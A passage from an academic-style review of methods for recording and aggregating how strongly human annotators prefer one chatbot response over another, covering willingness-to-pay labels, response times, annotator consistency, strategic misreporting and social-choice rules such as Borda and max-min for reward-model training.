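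This loss recovers the preferred model given unlimited data covering every pair, if the developer's utility adds up across prompts and each extra dollar is worth the same. A $5 improvement then counts as much as five $1 improvements. Whitfill and Slocum point out that a rating scale lacks this property, because a response rated 5 isn't necessarily five times as good as one rated 1.

Five annotators supplied more than 25,000 of these labels for pairs drawn from Chatbot Arena and a dataset by the AI company Anthropic. They did not spend real money. Some labels were given relative to a reference improvement worth 1 instead of in dollars. The annotators reported that the extra question slowed each judgement by only about 6–10%, but their agreement in a small overlapping sample was about 67%.

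One pair received a high value of 6.34. It consisted of a full answer about common data structures and a response that contained only "#NAME?". A pair of accurate answers about the nuclear family, which differed mainly in formality, received 0.13. The difference makes sense, but "#NAME?" looks like a spreadsheet error, so the high value may reflect a damaged file rather than a language model's mistake.

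Whitfill and Slocum divided each annotator's values by their standard deviation. If all five annotators were estimating the same developer's preference in different units, this would simply put the estimates on one scale. If they were expressing their own preferences, it would be a choice about fairness, as it is when Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord equalise variance. Each training example came from only one annotator, so differences between the annotators' prompts could also affect the scaling.

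Whitfill and Slocum first tested how well models trained with each method predicted willingness to pay on new pairs. Training on willingness-to-pay values reduced the squared error by 56% compared with standard DPO. This shows that the values contain a learnable signal, but the test favours training on them because they are also what the models had to predict.

### Three tests of willingness to pay

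The first of the three main experiments examined choices between whole models. In each of 401 trials, two simplified models differed on only three prompts. Annotators compared the responses to each prompt, stated their willingness to pay, and then said which model they preferred overall. Training on the stated values put more weight on the preferred model in 90.3% of trials, compared with 83.3% for standard DPO.

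The two methods chose differently in only 48 trials. In those, the choice based on values was at least as good as the alternative 44 times, and the choice based on comparisons 16 times, with both counted as correct when the annotator was indifferent. This difference of 28 trials accounts for the entire seven-point advantage. The result is direct evidence that recorded values can improve trade-offs between prompts, though comparisons led to the same model on most sets of three prompts. Whitfill and Slocum disclose that they tried several designs in a pilot and expanded this one after promising results, which may have made the gain look larger.

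The second experiment used an existing reward model in place of human annotators and treated its scores as the true utilities. One version of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model was trained only on which response scored higher, and another on the exact difference in scores. Training on exact differences produced a 50% higher average reward and achieved more in 2,000 steps than standard DPO did in 14,000. However, the labels contained no human error, and the same source of reward supplied both the labels and the final scores. The experiment therefore shows how much accurate intensity data could help, but it doesn't measure the benefit of using real annotators' reports.

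The third experiment used the human labels to train the Mistral model.

| Measure | Standard DPO | Trained on willingness to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with annotators on new pairs | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by willingness to pay | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, weighted by importance as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Agreement where the main difference was substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
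| Agreement where the main difference was style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Win rate against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Consistent with the theory, training on values barely changed the number of correct choices, but it shifted some of them from pairs that differed in minor matters of style to pairs that annotators considered important. It hardly changed results on tests of knowledge and reasoning such as MMLU, where the scores were 56.7% and 56.4%.

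The size of the effect is less convincing. Agreement of 51% is close to chance, so standard DPO had learned little about these annotators' choices. The results also depended heavily on the strength of the training penalty for moving away from the original model. With a weaker penalty, agreement was 50% for DPO and 65% for the new method. With a stronger penalty, it was 34% for both, which is worse than chance. The Arena-Hard gain is about ten of 500 prompts, and Whitfill and Slocum give no margin of error for it.

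### Ranking comparisons by strength

Measuring willingness to pay requires an extra question and a meaningful unit. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) requires only a signal of which of two preferences is stronger. The method groups comparisons so that this signal is meaningful within each group, for example by putting all of one annotator's judgements together. It ranks the comparisons in each group from strongest to weakest preference and trains the reward model to reproduce the ranking.

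For a group of two comparisons, let g₁ be the score gap between the chosen and rejected responses in the stronger one, and g₂ the gap in the weaker one. The probability that the model gives to the observed ranking is

exp(g₁) / (exp(g₁) + exp(g₂) + 1) × exp(g₂) / (exp(g₂) + 1)

The 1 in each denominator represents an imaginary comparison with a gap of zero, placed last, which trains the model to give the chosen response the higher score. If the gaps are 2 and 1, this probability is 0.49. If they are 1 and 2, so that the weaker preference has the larger gap, it falls to 0.22. Standard training gives 0.64 in both cases because it treats each comparison separately. With only one comparison in a group, the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry.

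In simulations with known utilities, Kaufmann and colleagues ranked comparisons by response time, assuming that people decide faster when their preferences are strong. Their method needed 61–83% as much data as standard training to perform equally well. It grouped comparisons by simulated annotator, so that an annotator who was naturally fast would not appear to have strong preferences. A method that predicted utility gaps directly from response times did worse than standard training because it ignored differences in speed between annotators.

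They then trained on MultiPref, the dataset in which several people judged each pair, and found that the results, averaged over 30 runs, depended heavily on the signal.

- Ranking pairs by how many of the four annotators agreed improved the score on the benchmark RewardBench 2 by 3.0 percentage points. It matched standard training with about 30% fewer pairs.
- Ranking by stated strength, "slight" or "clear", improved it by 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant.
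- Response time performed poorly, perhaps because annotators also had to answer other questions and write justifications while the clock was running.

The successful signal measures how much people agree, not how strongly any individual feels. A pair on which four people all slightly prefer x will rank above a pair on which three people strongly prefer x and the fourth strongly prefers y. Using agreement should help reward models distinguish divisive pairs from unanimous ones, but it gives an intense minority no extra influence. The result for stated strength, which is more relevant to Maskin's question, was close to zero.

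Kaufmann and colleagues tested random strength rankings separately and found that even these beat the main standard model on new MultiPref pairs, though not on RewardBench 2. The ranking loss apparently reduces overfitting whether or not the rankings are meaningful. In smaller experiments on simulated robots and driving, reward models and behaviour generally improved, but many of the differences were within the margin of error.

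### Response times and the average preference

Of these studies, *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) addresses disagreement most directly. It proves that choices and response times together can reveal the average utility difference in a group of anonymous people, even if each person makes only one choice.

The proof relies on the drift-diffusion model, a standard account of decision-making in psychology. A person comparing x and y accumulates noisy evidence, and the total drifts at an average rate v, equal to the utility of x minus the utility of y. The person chooses x when the total reaches a boundary b and y when it reaches −b, so a stronger preference leads to a faster and more reliable choice. Without the response times, the model reduces to Bradley–Terry, and the person chooses x with probability 1/(1 + exp(−2bv)).

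In the Pell Grant example, mentioning the grant raises average utility by 1.2 units, but if b is 0.5, only 41.5% of choices favour it. Response times add information about the strength of each preference. Under this model, the students who gain 10 units take 0.05 units of time on average to choose, while those who lose 1 unit take 0.23 because their preference is much weaker.

Echenique and colleagues derive a weight for each response time that corrects the result. In this example, a choice made after 0.05 units of time has a weight of about 8, and one made after 0.25 units has a weight of about 0.3. If choices for the grant count as positive and choices against it as negative, the average of the weighted choices approaches the correct value of 1.2 as the amount of data grows. No other smooth weighting does this for every possible mix of preferences.

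The developer also needs to know b, which can be estimated from the fastest responses because very quick decisions depend mainly on how much evidence is needed to decide and hardly at all on preference strength. The method extends to linear reward models, where it recovers the average of everyone's feature weights. It lowers the worst-case distortion ratio to 1, whereas the ratio is at least about β/2 with choices alone.

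This result depends on all annotators having the same boundary, meaning they are equally cautious, because that provides a common scale for comparing people. If some annotators are hasty, the method will treat their speed as strong preference and give them too much influence. Kaufmann and colleagues reduce this problem by comparing response times only within one person's judgements, but that requires knowing who made each judgement, and it does not show whether one person cares more than another.

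In simulations, the error of the new method kept falling as data accumulated, while the error of a choice-only Bradley–Terry model levelled off above zero. The test on real data used 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller reward today and a larger one later. Echenique and colleagues estimated how much the participants cared on average about the amount and the delay. With 5,000 choices, the direction of their estimate was within about 4 degrees of the target, compared with 6 to 7 degrees when they used choices alone.

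Both errors are small, and the task had only two features. Annotators comparing long responses spend much of their time reading, which may explain some of the difficulty with MultiPref. Echenique and colleagues note that standard datasets for training language models do not yet record response times, so their method has not been tested on them.

### Learning strength without recording it

*MixDPO*, by Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), uses neither strength labels nor response times. Standard DPO multiplies every reward gap d by a fixed number s, which determines how sharply choices should follow rewards. MixDPO assumes that s varies from one comparison to another and learns its distribution:

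loss = −log(average over s of 1 / (1 + exp(−s × d)))

The training data do not show which comparisons had a high or low s, so two comparisons with the same d receive the same loss, however strongly the annotators felt. Letting s vary does, however, reduce the influence of choices that contradict the model. Suppose annotators choose a response that the model scores 4 points below its rival. With s fixed at 1, the gradient of the loss with respect to d has a magnitude of 0.98. If s is equally likely to be 0.2 or 1.8, its average is still 1, but the magnitude drops to 0.14. This could protect training from careless mistakes, but it could also weaken the influence of a minority with unusual views.

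Imai and colleagues trained two small language models on three datasets. PRISM and Community Alignment contain judgements from diverse groups of people, and Anthropic HH covers general helpfulness and harmlessness. The table shows how often GPT-4 Turbo preferred each trained model's responses to those of the same model before preference training. Log-normal and gamma are two possible distributions for s.

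| Dataset and model | Standard DPO | MixDPO, log-normal | MixDPO, gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, Pythia-2.8B | 51.1% | 59.6% | 62.3% |
| PRISM, Llama-3.2-1B | 65.0% | 67.6% | 67.9% |
| Community Alignment, Pythia-2.8B | 35.9% | 41.2% | 47.6% |
| Community Alignment, Llama-3.2-1B | 70.7% | 70.8% | 67.5% |
| Anthropic HH, Pythia-2.8B | 69.3% | 71.7% | 58.2% |
| Anthropic HH, Llama-3.2-1B | 71.6% | 73.8% | 54.9% |

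The log-normal version did at least slightly better than DPO every time, though only its gain on PRISM with Pythia was statistically significant. The gamma version gained 11.2 points in that setting but lost 11.1 and 16.7 points on Anthropic HH. These losses contradict the paper's claim that the method improves results for subgroups without affecting overall performance.

The evidence on subgroups comes from PRISM. For Pythia, both versions increased the average margin (how much more probable the model makes the preferred response than the rejected one) across groups defined by age, gender, education and employment. Larger margins do not necessarily mean that more people get the response they prefer, because a model can increase them by widening gaps that already favored the preferred response. Standard DPO also used only one value of s, 0.1, while MixDPO could adjust the average s during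 training, so some of MixDPO's advantage may come from finding a better average and not from allowing s to vary.

### The missing comparison with Borda

None of these studies compares recorded intensity with an explicit Borda count. Echenique and colleagues come closest, because they say that Bradley–Terry training on choices alone converges to the Borda result. But their simplest simulation has only two options, where Borda gives the same result as majority rule, and their other simulations use linear scores, which may not be able to reproduce the Borda order.

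This is partly because NVIDIA's annotators and those of Whitfill and Slocum judged two responses at a time, so there were no other responses from which to infer a rank gap. In a useful test, several people would rank and grade at least three responses to each prompt. A developer could then train one reward model on the Borda points and another on the grades, using the same people's judgments of the same responses.

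The test would also need an independent measure of success. Scoring both reward models by how well they predict grades would favour the one trained on grades, and counting agreement with majorities could penalise both for taking account of intensity. Alternatively, the same people could use both finished language models and report which serves them better and by how much. Even then, combining their reports would require deciding how to compare one person's gain with another's loss.

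## Whether annotators' intensity reports are reliable, comparable and honest

A reward model that uses recorded intensity depends on what annotators mean by their marks. The same person may call the same response "much better" one day and "slightly better" the next. Two people may use the same words for preferences of different strength. Someone who cares about the outcome may exaggerate. The training experiments mostly assumed the marks were accurate, so their results don't show how serious these problems are.

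### Whether strong preferences hold up

If strength labels mean anything, annotators should be more likely to agree with a preference that others report as strong. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, tested this on HelpSteer3, an NVIDIA dataset in which annotators rate from 1 to 3 how much better one response is than another. For each pair of responses, they set aside one annotator's judgement and kept the case only if all the other annotators chose the same response. They then averaged the strengths those annotators reported and checked whether the remaining annotator agreed.

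| Average strength reported by the others | Judgements set aside | Share that agreed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.5 | 3,236 | 96.35% |
| Between 1.5 and 2.5 | 1,864 | 100% |
| 2.5 to 3 | 2,065 | 100% |

Agreement was 3.65 percentage points higher in the top band than in the bottom one (95% confidence interval 2.98 to 4.32). The difference was 4.2 points in a larger part of the dataset, which had 57,566 judgements. Khorasani and colleagues fixed the bands and the success criterion in advance.

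There was very little disagreement to predict, however. The totals are consistent with three annotators agreeing on 2,349 pairs and one of the three dissenting on 118. By comparison, the study of individual labels described earlier classed 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs as divisive.

Filtering may explain the perfect scores, if NVIDIA's team dropped pairs whose labels were more than two points apart, as it did with HelpSteer2. When two annotators average more than 1.5, at least one of them must have given a 2 or a 3. A third annotator who preferred the other response would be at least three points away from that label, so the filter would have removed the pair. Agreement in the upper two bands would then be 100% regardless of what the labels meant.

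Khorasani and colleagues think the labels carry information, but warn that the audit doesn't show that they are evenly spaced or calibrated. The step from 1 to 2 may be larger or smaller than the step from 2 to 3, and a 3 doesn't correspond to any known level of confidence. A loss that gives "much better" three times the weight of "slightly better" therefore relies on an assumption that the audit doesn't support.

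The audit also can't distinguish a large difference in value from one that is just easy to see. An annotator may rate a correct sum far above an incorrect one because the error matters a lot or because it is obvious. Since the test required the other annotators to agree, it provides no evidence about disputed pairs, where intensity could change the result.

### Ratings without a settled preference

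Drawing on decades of survey research, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that some annotations don't record a preference at all. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that people who answered the same political question months apart often gave almost unrelated answers. Later experiments showed that people can choose A over B yet give B the higher numerical rating, so a developer who collects both choices and scores may find that they conflict.

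Ghafouri and colleagues' main evidence about chatbots comes from PRISM, a dataset that Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) describe in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. Its participants talked to language models and rated each response on a slider running from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a score from 1 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for people who had rated nearly identical exchanges more than once. In 136 of 683 such comparisons (20%), the two scores differed by at least 15 points.

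In 44 of these cases the prompt, response and model were identical. One person scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another scored the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and 54. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 as "non-attitudes", where the person had no real preference to report, and 14 as preferences constructed on the spot. They had selected these cases for being inconsistent, so the proportions don't show how common non-attitudes are among annotations in general. PRISM participants also saw up to four responses at once, and a greeting may look better beside three poor ones than beside three good ones.

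They found similar swings in PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. When two prompts had the same meaning but different wording, 16.7% of people's ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a rewording of it.

Inconsistent annotators also tended to rate prompts as less harmful. The more consistent half gave ratings 13.2 points higher on average, and removing the least consistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency doesn't average out like random noise. The scale could explain part of the link between consistency and higher ratings, though, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues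 leave open whether removing inconsistent annotators would improve a reward model.

Ghafouri and colleagues report that the inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks, which is evidence against the simpler explanation that people were careless. One could also reply that better statistical models could absorb the noise, which seems reasonable for choices. If someone picks A over B in 75% of contexts, pooled choices will correctly show a weak preference. Scores are more easily distorted, because someone with no opinion can put 90 points between two greetings, and a rule that adds scores will treat this as a very strong preference. Such errors may cancel out over hundreds of people, but a typical pair of responses gets only a few judgements.

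Borda does not solve this problem, because it requires a full ranking even from people who have no preference. An annotator who can't tell five greetings apart must still put four places between the first and the last, whereas a rating scale would let them give all five the same mark.

### How people use rating scales

Kirk and colleagues collected scores in PRISM partly because scores show how strongly people feel and because a researcher can turn scores into rankings but not the reverse. They hid the numbers so that participants wouldn't anchor on them. They acknowledge that scoring is more demanding than ranking and adds noise, and that scores are less comparable between people. Comparability matters in a dataset with 1,500 participants from 75 countries.

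Some annotators use only a narrow part of a 0–100 scale, some stretch their scores across all of it, and some give higher scores throughout. *PEBS* (2026) points out that a reward model trained on the pooled scores fits an average rater who may not resemble any actual person. The classical remedy is partial pooling, which estimates how each annotator uses the scale but pulls the estimate towards the group's average when the annotator has given few scores. This adjustment helps because five scores near 80 may come from a lenient annotator or from a strict one who happened to see five good responses.

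Ratings also depend on whether annotators read or hear a response. In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), new participants rated responses from PRISM. Those who read the responses gave almost the same average score as the original participants, while those who heard them gave scores about seven points higher. Such a shift would distort a comparison between a spoken response and a written one, but not between two spoken responses.

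A detailed recent study of differences between cultures concerns music rather than chatbots. In *Cross-cultural evaluation of taste—sound correspondences in AI-generated music* (Spanio, Zampini and colleagues, 2026), 361 people in Japan, Argentina and Italy each rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how well 12 words, such as "sweet", "bitter" and "sad", described three AI-generated clips.

| | Japan | Argentina | Italy |
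|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating | 2.69 | 1.98 | 1.97 |
| Share of ratings at 1 or 5 | 26% | 48% | 47% |

When a developer adds raw scores, people who habitually use the ends of the scale have more influence because their ratings put wider gaps between options. The usual correction is to subtract each person's average from their ratings and divide the results by their standard deviation, as in variance normalisation.

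When Spanio and colleagues standardised each listener's ratings, the overall difference between countries disappeared. They infer that most of the difference came from how people used the scale. But standardising gives everyone an average of zero, so it would have removed the difference even if Japanese listeners really had heard more of every quality in the music. The much lower share of extreme ratings in Japan is better evidence that people used the scale differently.

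Standardising left differences in the pattern of ratings about as large as before. For example, listeners in Italy and Japan mostly described rough, dissonant clips as sour, while listeners in Argentina described them as bitter. The groups may have heard the clips differently or used the words differently. A similar problem can affect judgements of chatbots. Ghafouri and colleagues note that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Each may apply their own meaning consistently, so repeating the question would not reveal the difference.

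### What standardising keeps and removes

Suppose Eva and Finn each rate the same four responses.

| Person | Ratings | Standardised ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Eva | 100, 100, 100, 96 | 0.58, 0.58, 0.58, −1.73 |
| Finn | 100, 100, 100, 20 | 0.58, 0.58, 0.58, −1.73 |

Standardising keeps the order of each person's ratings and the relative sizes of the gaps between them, but it removes the difference between Eva's small reservation about the last response and Finn's strong dislike of it. This correction is right if Finn just uses more of the scale than Eva, but if he has more at stake, it discards the information that the developer wanted. The ratings can't show which is true, even when everyone rates the same responses, though that does rule out the possibility that Finn saw worse ones.

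Eva's case also shows why limits on a scale cause trouble. She may think all four responses are excellent, but standardising turns her four-point difference into a large one. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024), a study in which the raters were language models, avoids rescaling because rescaling a set of uniformly "very positive" ratings could create disagreement where there may be none.

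Correcting for annotators' nationality or personality may not work well, although it would be easier than studying each person's ratings. *Response Style Characterization for Repeated Measures Using the Visual Analogue Scale* (2024) found that people used sliders differently, which could distort comparisons between them, and that these differences had little to do with personality. The sample was small and entirely Japanese, so the result may not hold elsewhere.

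Money might provide a common unit, and Whitfill and Slocum suggest that willingness to pay is naturally calibrated across annotators. But they standardised each annotator's amounts before training, so their experiments don't show whether the raw dollar amounts were comparable.

Rankings are unaffected by differences in how annotators use a rating scale, which gives Borda an advantage over adding raw scores when annotators come from different cultures. But Borda also discards real differences in how much people care.

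### When exaggeration pays

Suppose 60 of 100 annotators prefer x to y by 1 point, and the other 40 prefer y to x by 1 point. If everyone reports honestly, x leads by 20 points in total.

| What annotators report | Points for x | Points for y | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone reports 1 | 60 | 40 | x |
| The minority reports 10 | 60 | 400 | y |
| Everyone reports 10 | 600 | 400 | x |

Any report above 1.5 lets the minority win. The majority can respond by exaggerating too, and once everyone reports the maximum, adding scores is the same as majority rule. If the 40 people really cared ten times as much, y would be the better choice in total, but the scores could no longer show it. The result is worst when only some people exaggerate, because the rule then rewards those who are most willing to lie.

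Standardising over many prompts offers some protection against exaggeration, because someone who reports a strength of 10 on every prompt ends up with no more influence than someone who always reports 1. Annotators can still cheat by understating their preferences where they expect to win anyway and overstating them where the result is close.

Borda creates a different opportunity for dishonest reporting. Suppose three people rank the options x, y, z and two rank them y, x, z, with two points for first place, one for second and none for last. Then x wins with eight points to seven for y. If the two people who prefer y falsely put x last, a tactic voting theorists call burying, their rankings become y, z, x, and y wins by seven points to six. This works because z now lies between y and x, and MIIA allows such a change to affect the result.

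The other three can retaliate by putting y last. Then x wins again with six points, but z comes second with five, even though everyone really thinks it is the worst option.

An annotator can do this without submitting a ranking. Siththaranjan and colleagues pointed out that standard reward training can also encourage false reports because it follows the Borda order. In this example, the two annotators would choose z over x whenever they saw that pair. This lie may be easier to notice than an inflated score because everyone else chooses x, but the developer would have to distinguish it from an unusual but sincere preference.

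### Whether scores invite more lying than rankings

Maskin claims that scores invite more lying than rankings, even with only two options, and cites Dasgupta and Maskin (2020), *Strategy-Proofness, Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives, and Majority Rule*. In their example, a voter thinks candidate x deserves 8 out of 10 and candidate y deserves 7, but gives x the best chance of winning by reporting 10 and 1.

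Dasgupta and Maskin generalise this by proving that any strategy-proof and decisive rule must depend only on rankings. A rule is strategy-proof if nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences, and decisive if it produces a clear winner except in rare ties. To see why the theorem holds with two options, suppose two people both prefer x, but the rule responds differently to their scores. One set of scores must then do more to help x win, so the person with the other set can gain by copying it. In an idealised electorate with infinitely many voters, no individual can change the result, so the theorem also covers groups who lie together.

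The theorem supports Maskin's claim about two options, and annotators usually see two responses at a time. They can exaggerate a strength label but not a plain choice. With more options, the theorem does not favour Borda, because depending only on rankings is necessary for strategy-proofness but not sufficient. It also does not measure how much damage lying causes. A Borda voter can stretch a one-place gap to at most two places with three options, but to nine places with ten options, which is close to what a ten-point scale allows.

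Anyone who rejects scores because they encourage lying also has to consider the rest of the paper, which favours majority rule. To strategy-proofness, Dasgupta and Maskin add the Pareto principle, anonymity, neutrality and a version of IIA under which removing losing candidates can't change the winner. If any rule satisfies all these conditions for some range of preferences, it must be majority rule. Borda fails both strategy-proofness and this version of IIA. Maskin can still argue that information about intensity justifies tolerating some lying, but a supporter of scores can make the same argument.

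### Strategic annotators in reward training

Annotators can manipulate a reward model even through plain choices, because its features connect different responses and prompts. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies annotators who want to influence the finished language model. Each annotator has a linear reward function whose weights reflect their preferences. They make Bradley–Terry choices, but may answer as though they had different weights.

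Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that two existing methods for combining diverse preferences are not strategy-proof. One is designed to maximise average utility, and the other to help the worst-off annotator. For the first method, they show that a single strategic annotator can make the result almost arbitrarily bad for the group by pretending to care about a feature that matters to nobody. For example, suppose nobody cares about bullet points, but the responses that support this annotator's side of a dispute contain them. The annotator can raise those responses' scores by pretending to love bullet points.

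With k annotators, any strategy-proof method, meaning one where no annotator can gain by misreporting, delivers at most 1/k of the best achievable average utility in the worst case, however much data the developer collects. With ten annotators, that is at most a tenth. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which implies that a strategy-proof method must either follow one annotator or always choose between the same two options. Average utility can then be low because everyone else disagrees with that annotator or because both options are almost worthless.

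Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore propose a method that reduces the gain from lying but doesn't eliminate it. It estimates each annotator's weights separately and takes the median of each weight across annotators. Because the estimates are uncertain, it then chooses the model that does best under the least favourable plausible values.

The median discourages exaggeration. Suppose five annotators' weights for brevity are −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3, so the mean and the median are both 1. If the last annotator reports 30 instead of 3, the mean rises to 6.4 but the median stays at 1.

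The guarantee requires linear rewards, a model whose average features the developer can adjust independently, and comparisons from each annotator that cover the full range of possible behaviour. Under these and some further restrictions, the most that an annotator can gain by lying shrinks as that annotator makes more comparisons. The loss in average utility also shrinks, roughly in line with

√(d/k) + k√(d/n)

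where d is the number of features, k the number of annotators and n the number of comparisons that each annotator makes. The formula leaves out factors for how well the data cover the relevant behaviour. More annotators reduce the first term but increase the second, so n has to be much larger than k²d for the bound to be useful. With ten annotators and five features, this means far more than 500 comparisons each. Real datasets often have many more annotators and far fewer comparisons from each.

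The median also removes most of the influence of honest intensity reports. In the Pell Grant example, mentioning the grant raises average utility but makes most students slightly worse off, so a method that follows the median would not mention it. The guarantee of high average utility therefore can't cover preferences this lopsided.

Other researchers would use payments, often by adapting the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, which charges people for the losses their reports cause others. Suppose six people value x at $1 more than y, and four value y at $1 more than x. If one of the four claims a preference worth $10, y wins by $13 to $6. Without that person, x would have won $6 to $3, so the other nine people lose $3 in total. The liar therefore pays $3 for a result worth $1 to them. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments impractical in many real settings.

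None of this work shows paid annotators lying to influence a model. Dasgupta and Maskin derive the incentive to lie from voting rules, and Kleine Buening and colleagues derive it from training methods. The errors that Ghafouri and colleagues found among paid participants in PRISM don't look strategic, since nobody could gain by scoring the same greeting 10, 50 and 100. Those participants earned £9 an hour whatever scores they gave, and Kirk and colleagues caution that crowdworkers' incentives may differ from those of the wider population.

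Exaggeration would also be hard to detect from scores alone. In the music study, nearly half of the ratings from Argentina and Italy were at one end of the scale, although the participants had no obvious reason to exaggerate. A developer who sees the same pattern in judgements about abortion can't tell whether the annotators are lying, have strong opinions, or tend to use the ends of a scale.

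## Comparisons of rules for combining annotator groups that disagree

A developer who knows which group each annotator belongs to can train a separate reward model for each group. The developer then needs a rule for choosing one response based on the groups' scores, and the rule matters even if every score is accurate. Suppose group A makes up 70% of annotators and group B the other 30%, and both use the same scale from 0 to 10.

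| | x | y | z | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A's scores | 10 | 9 | 0 | x |
| Group B's scores | 0 | 4 | 10 | z |
| Average Borda points | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 | x |
| Average score, weighted by group size | 7.0 | 7.5 | 3.0 | y |
| Score from the less satisfied group | 0 | 4 | 0 | y |

Group A, with 70 of every 100 annotators, ranks x one place above y, and group B, with the other 30, ranks y one place above x. The Borda rule treats these gaps as equal, so the larger group's preference for x prevails. But when annotators score the options, each member of group A puts x 1 point above y, while each member of group B puts y 4 points above x. For every 100 annotators, moving from x to y therefore lowers group A's total score by 70 points and raises group B's by 120.

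Borda never puts y alone in first place, whatever the groups' sizes or weights. Everyone ranks y second, so it always averages one point, while x averages more if group A has the majority and z averages more if group B does. The average score, by contrast, favours y whenever group B makes up between 20% and 60% of people. Borda passes over the obvious compromise here because nobody ranks it first, although Halpern and colleagues describe the rule as selecting compromise responses.

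Choosing x still benefits most people. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) argues more generally that when training falls short of the best average, some people gain from the shortfall and others lose.

In this example, each member of group A gains 1 point and each member of group B loses 4, which the paper calls an alignment externality.

### Protecting the worst-off group

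In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) proposed training a language model to make the least satisfied group as satisfied as possible. Their method can infer the groups from annotators' choices by alternating between guessing which group each annotator belongs to and fitting a reward model to each group. It then trains the language model to maximise the lowest average reward among the groups, with the usual penalty for drifting from the original model.

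Chakraborty and colleagues justify max-min training with a lower bound on how much a group loses when developers pool everyone's choices. The bound is proportional to 1 minus the group's share, so with two groups split 70 to 30, it is more than twice as high for the smaller group. In a test with film reviews, the majority wanted positive reviews and the minority wanted concise ones. Standard training produced positive reviews and ignored conciseness. Chakraborty and colleagues call their theorem an impossibility result, but it shows only that one model cannot be ideal for groups that want different things, which is equally true of a model trained with max-min.

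Max-min can also make a majority much worse off. In the two-group example, a language model could give y two thirds of the time and z one third, for an average of 6 in both groups. Compared with always giving y, each member of group B gains 2 points and each member of group A loses 3, although group A is more than twice as large. The overall average falls from 7.5 to 6.

Max-min also requires the developer to compare how well off the groups are, as well as how much they gain or lose. In the Pell Grant example, if omitting the grant is worth 0 to everyone, max-min omits it, because mentioning it would put the richer students at −1. If the developer instead starts the poorer students at −10 because they can't afford college, max-min includes the grant, because mentioning it would raise them to 0. The gains and losses are the same in both cases, so a rule that maximises the average would include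 the grant either way.

*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) describes two rules that balance the average score against equality. Risk-adjusted welfare subtracts a multiple α of the standard deviation from the average score, while Nash welfare averages the logarithms of people's scores. Suppose group B shrinks to 10% of people. Now x has the higher average, 9.0 to 8.5, but its standard deviation is 3.0 and y's is 1.5, so risk-adjusted welfare ranks y higher if α is above a third. Nash welfare ranks y higher however small group B is, because group B scores x at 0 and the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity. Nash welfare, like max-min, therefore depends heavily on where the scale starts.

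Max-min is also hard to use. *MPO* (2025) reports that balancing competing objectives makes training unstable and that training several reward models takes a lot of compute. *APPA* (2026) instead adjusts the groups' weights during training, and measures success by both the average and the lowest group score.

### Helpfulness against harmlessness

Siththaranjan and colleagues ran an early experiment in 2023 on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, which combines two labelling criteria rather than two groups of people. Annotators judged half the comparisons by which response was more helpful and half by which was less harmful. The researchers trained reward models on each half and on both together. They then tested the models on jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. Each prompt came with one safe and one harmful response.

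| Reward model | Scored the harmful response higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness data | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness data | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional, both, scored by average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distributional, both, scored by 1st percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The distributional models predict a range of possible scores for each response. A response that is helpful but harmful gets a wide range, because it scores well on one criterion and badly on the other. Scoring each response by its 1st percentile, close to its worst plausible value, resembles max-min but does not require anyone to record which criterion each annotator used. In one model, this more than halved the failure rate without reducing accuracy on helpfulness. In a second, the failure rate fell less, from 30.5% to 20.3%, and accuracy dropped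 by two points.

The experiment tested how reward models scored prewritten responses, not how chatbots trained on those scores behaved. It used a case where caution is clearly desirable, but scoring responses by a low percentile would also penalize a harmless response that divides opinion.

### Losses that imitate other voting rules

An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026), in *Differential Voting*, designed losses that imitate majority-based rules. One imitates the Kemeny rule, which picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest individual judgements:

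loss for one choice = 1 / (1 + exp((r(chosen) − r(rejected)) / τ))

Unlike the standard loss, this one never exceeds 1. When τ is small, it is close to 1 for each judgement that the scores contradict and close to 0 for each one they match. In Maskin's scenario 3, 45 people rank x, z, y and 55 rank y, x, z. The Borda order x, y, z contradicts 100 of their pairwise judgements, while the order y, x, z contradicts only 90, so the Kemeny rule puts y first.

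A second loss, meant to imitate the Copeland rule, rewards correct orderings through an S-shaped curve and penalizes large gaps between scores. An and colleagues prove that it matches the majority's preference on any single pair. Across several pairs, though, summing the loss over annotators gives larger majorities more weight, which Copeland does not do. A steep curve with a small penalty produces the Kemeny ranking, while a large penalty keeps the gaps on the nearly straight part of the curve and produces the Borda order.

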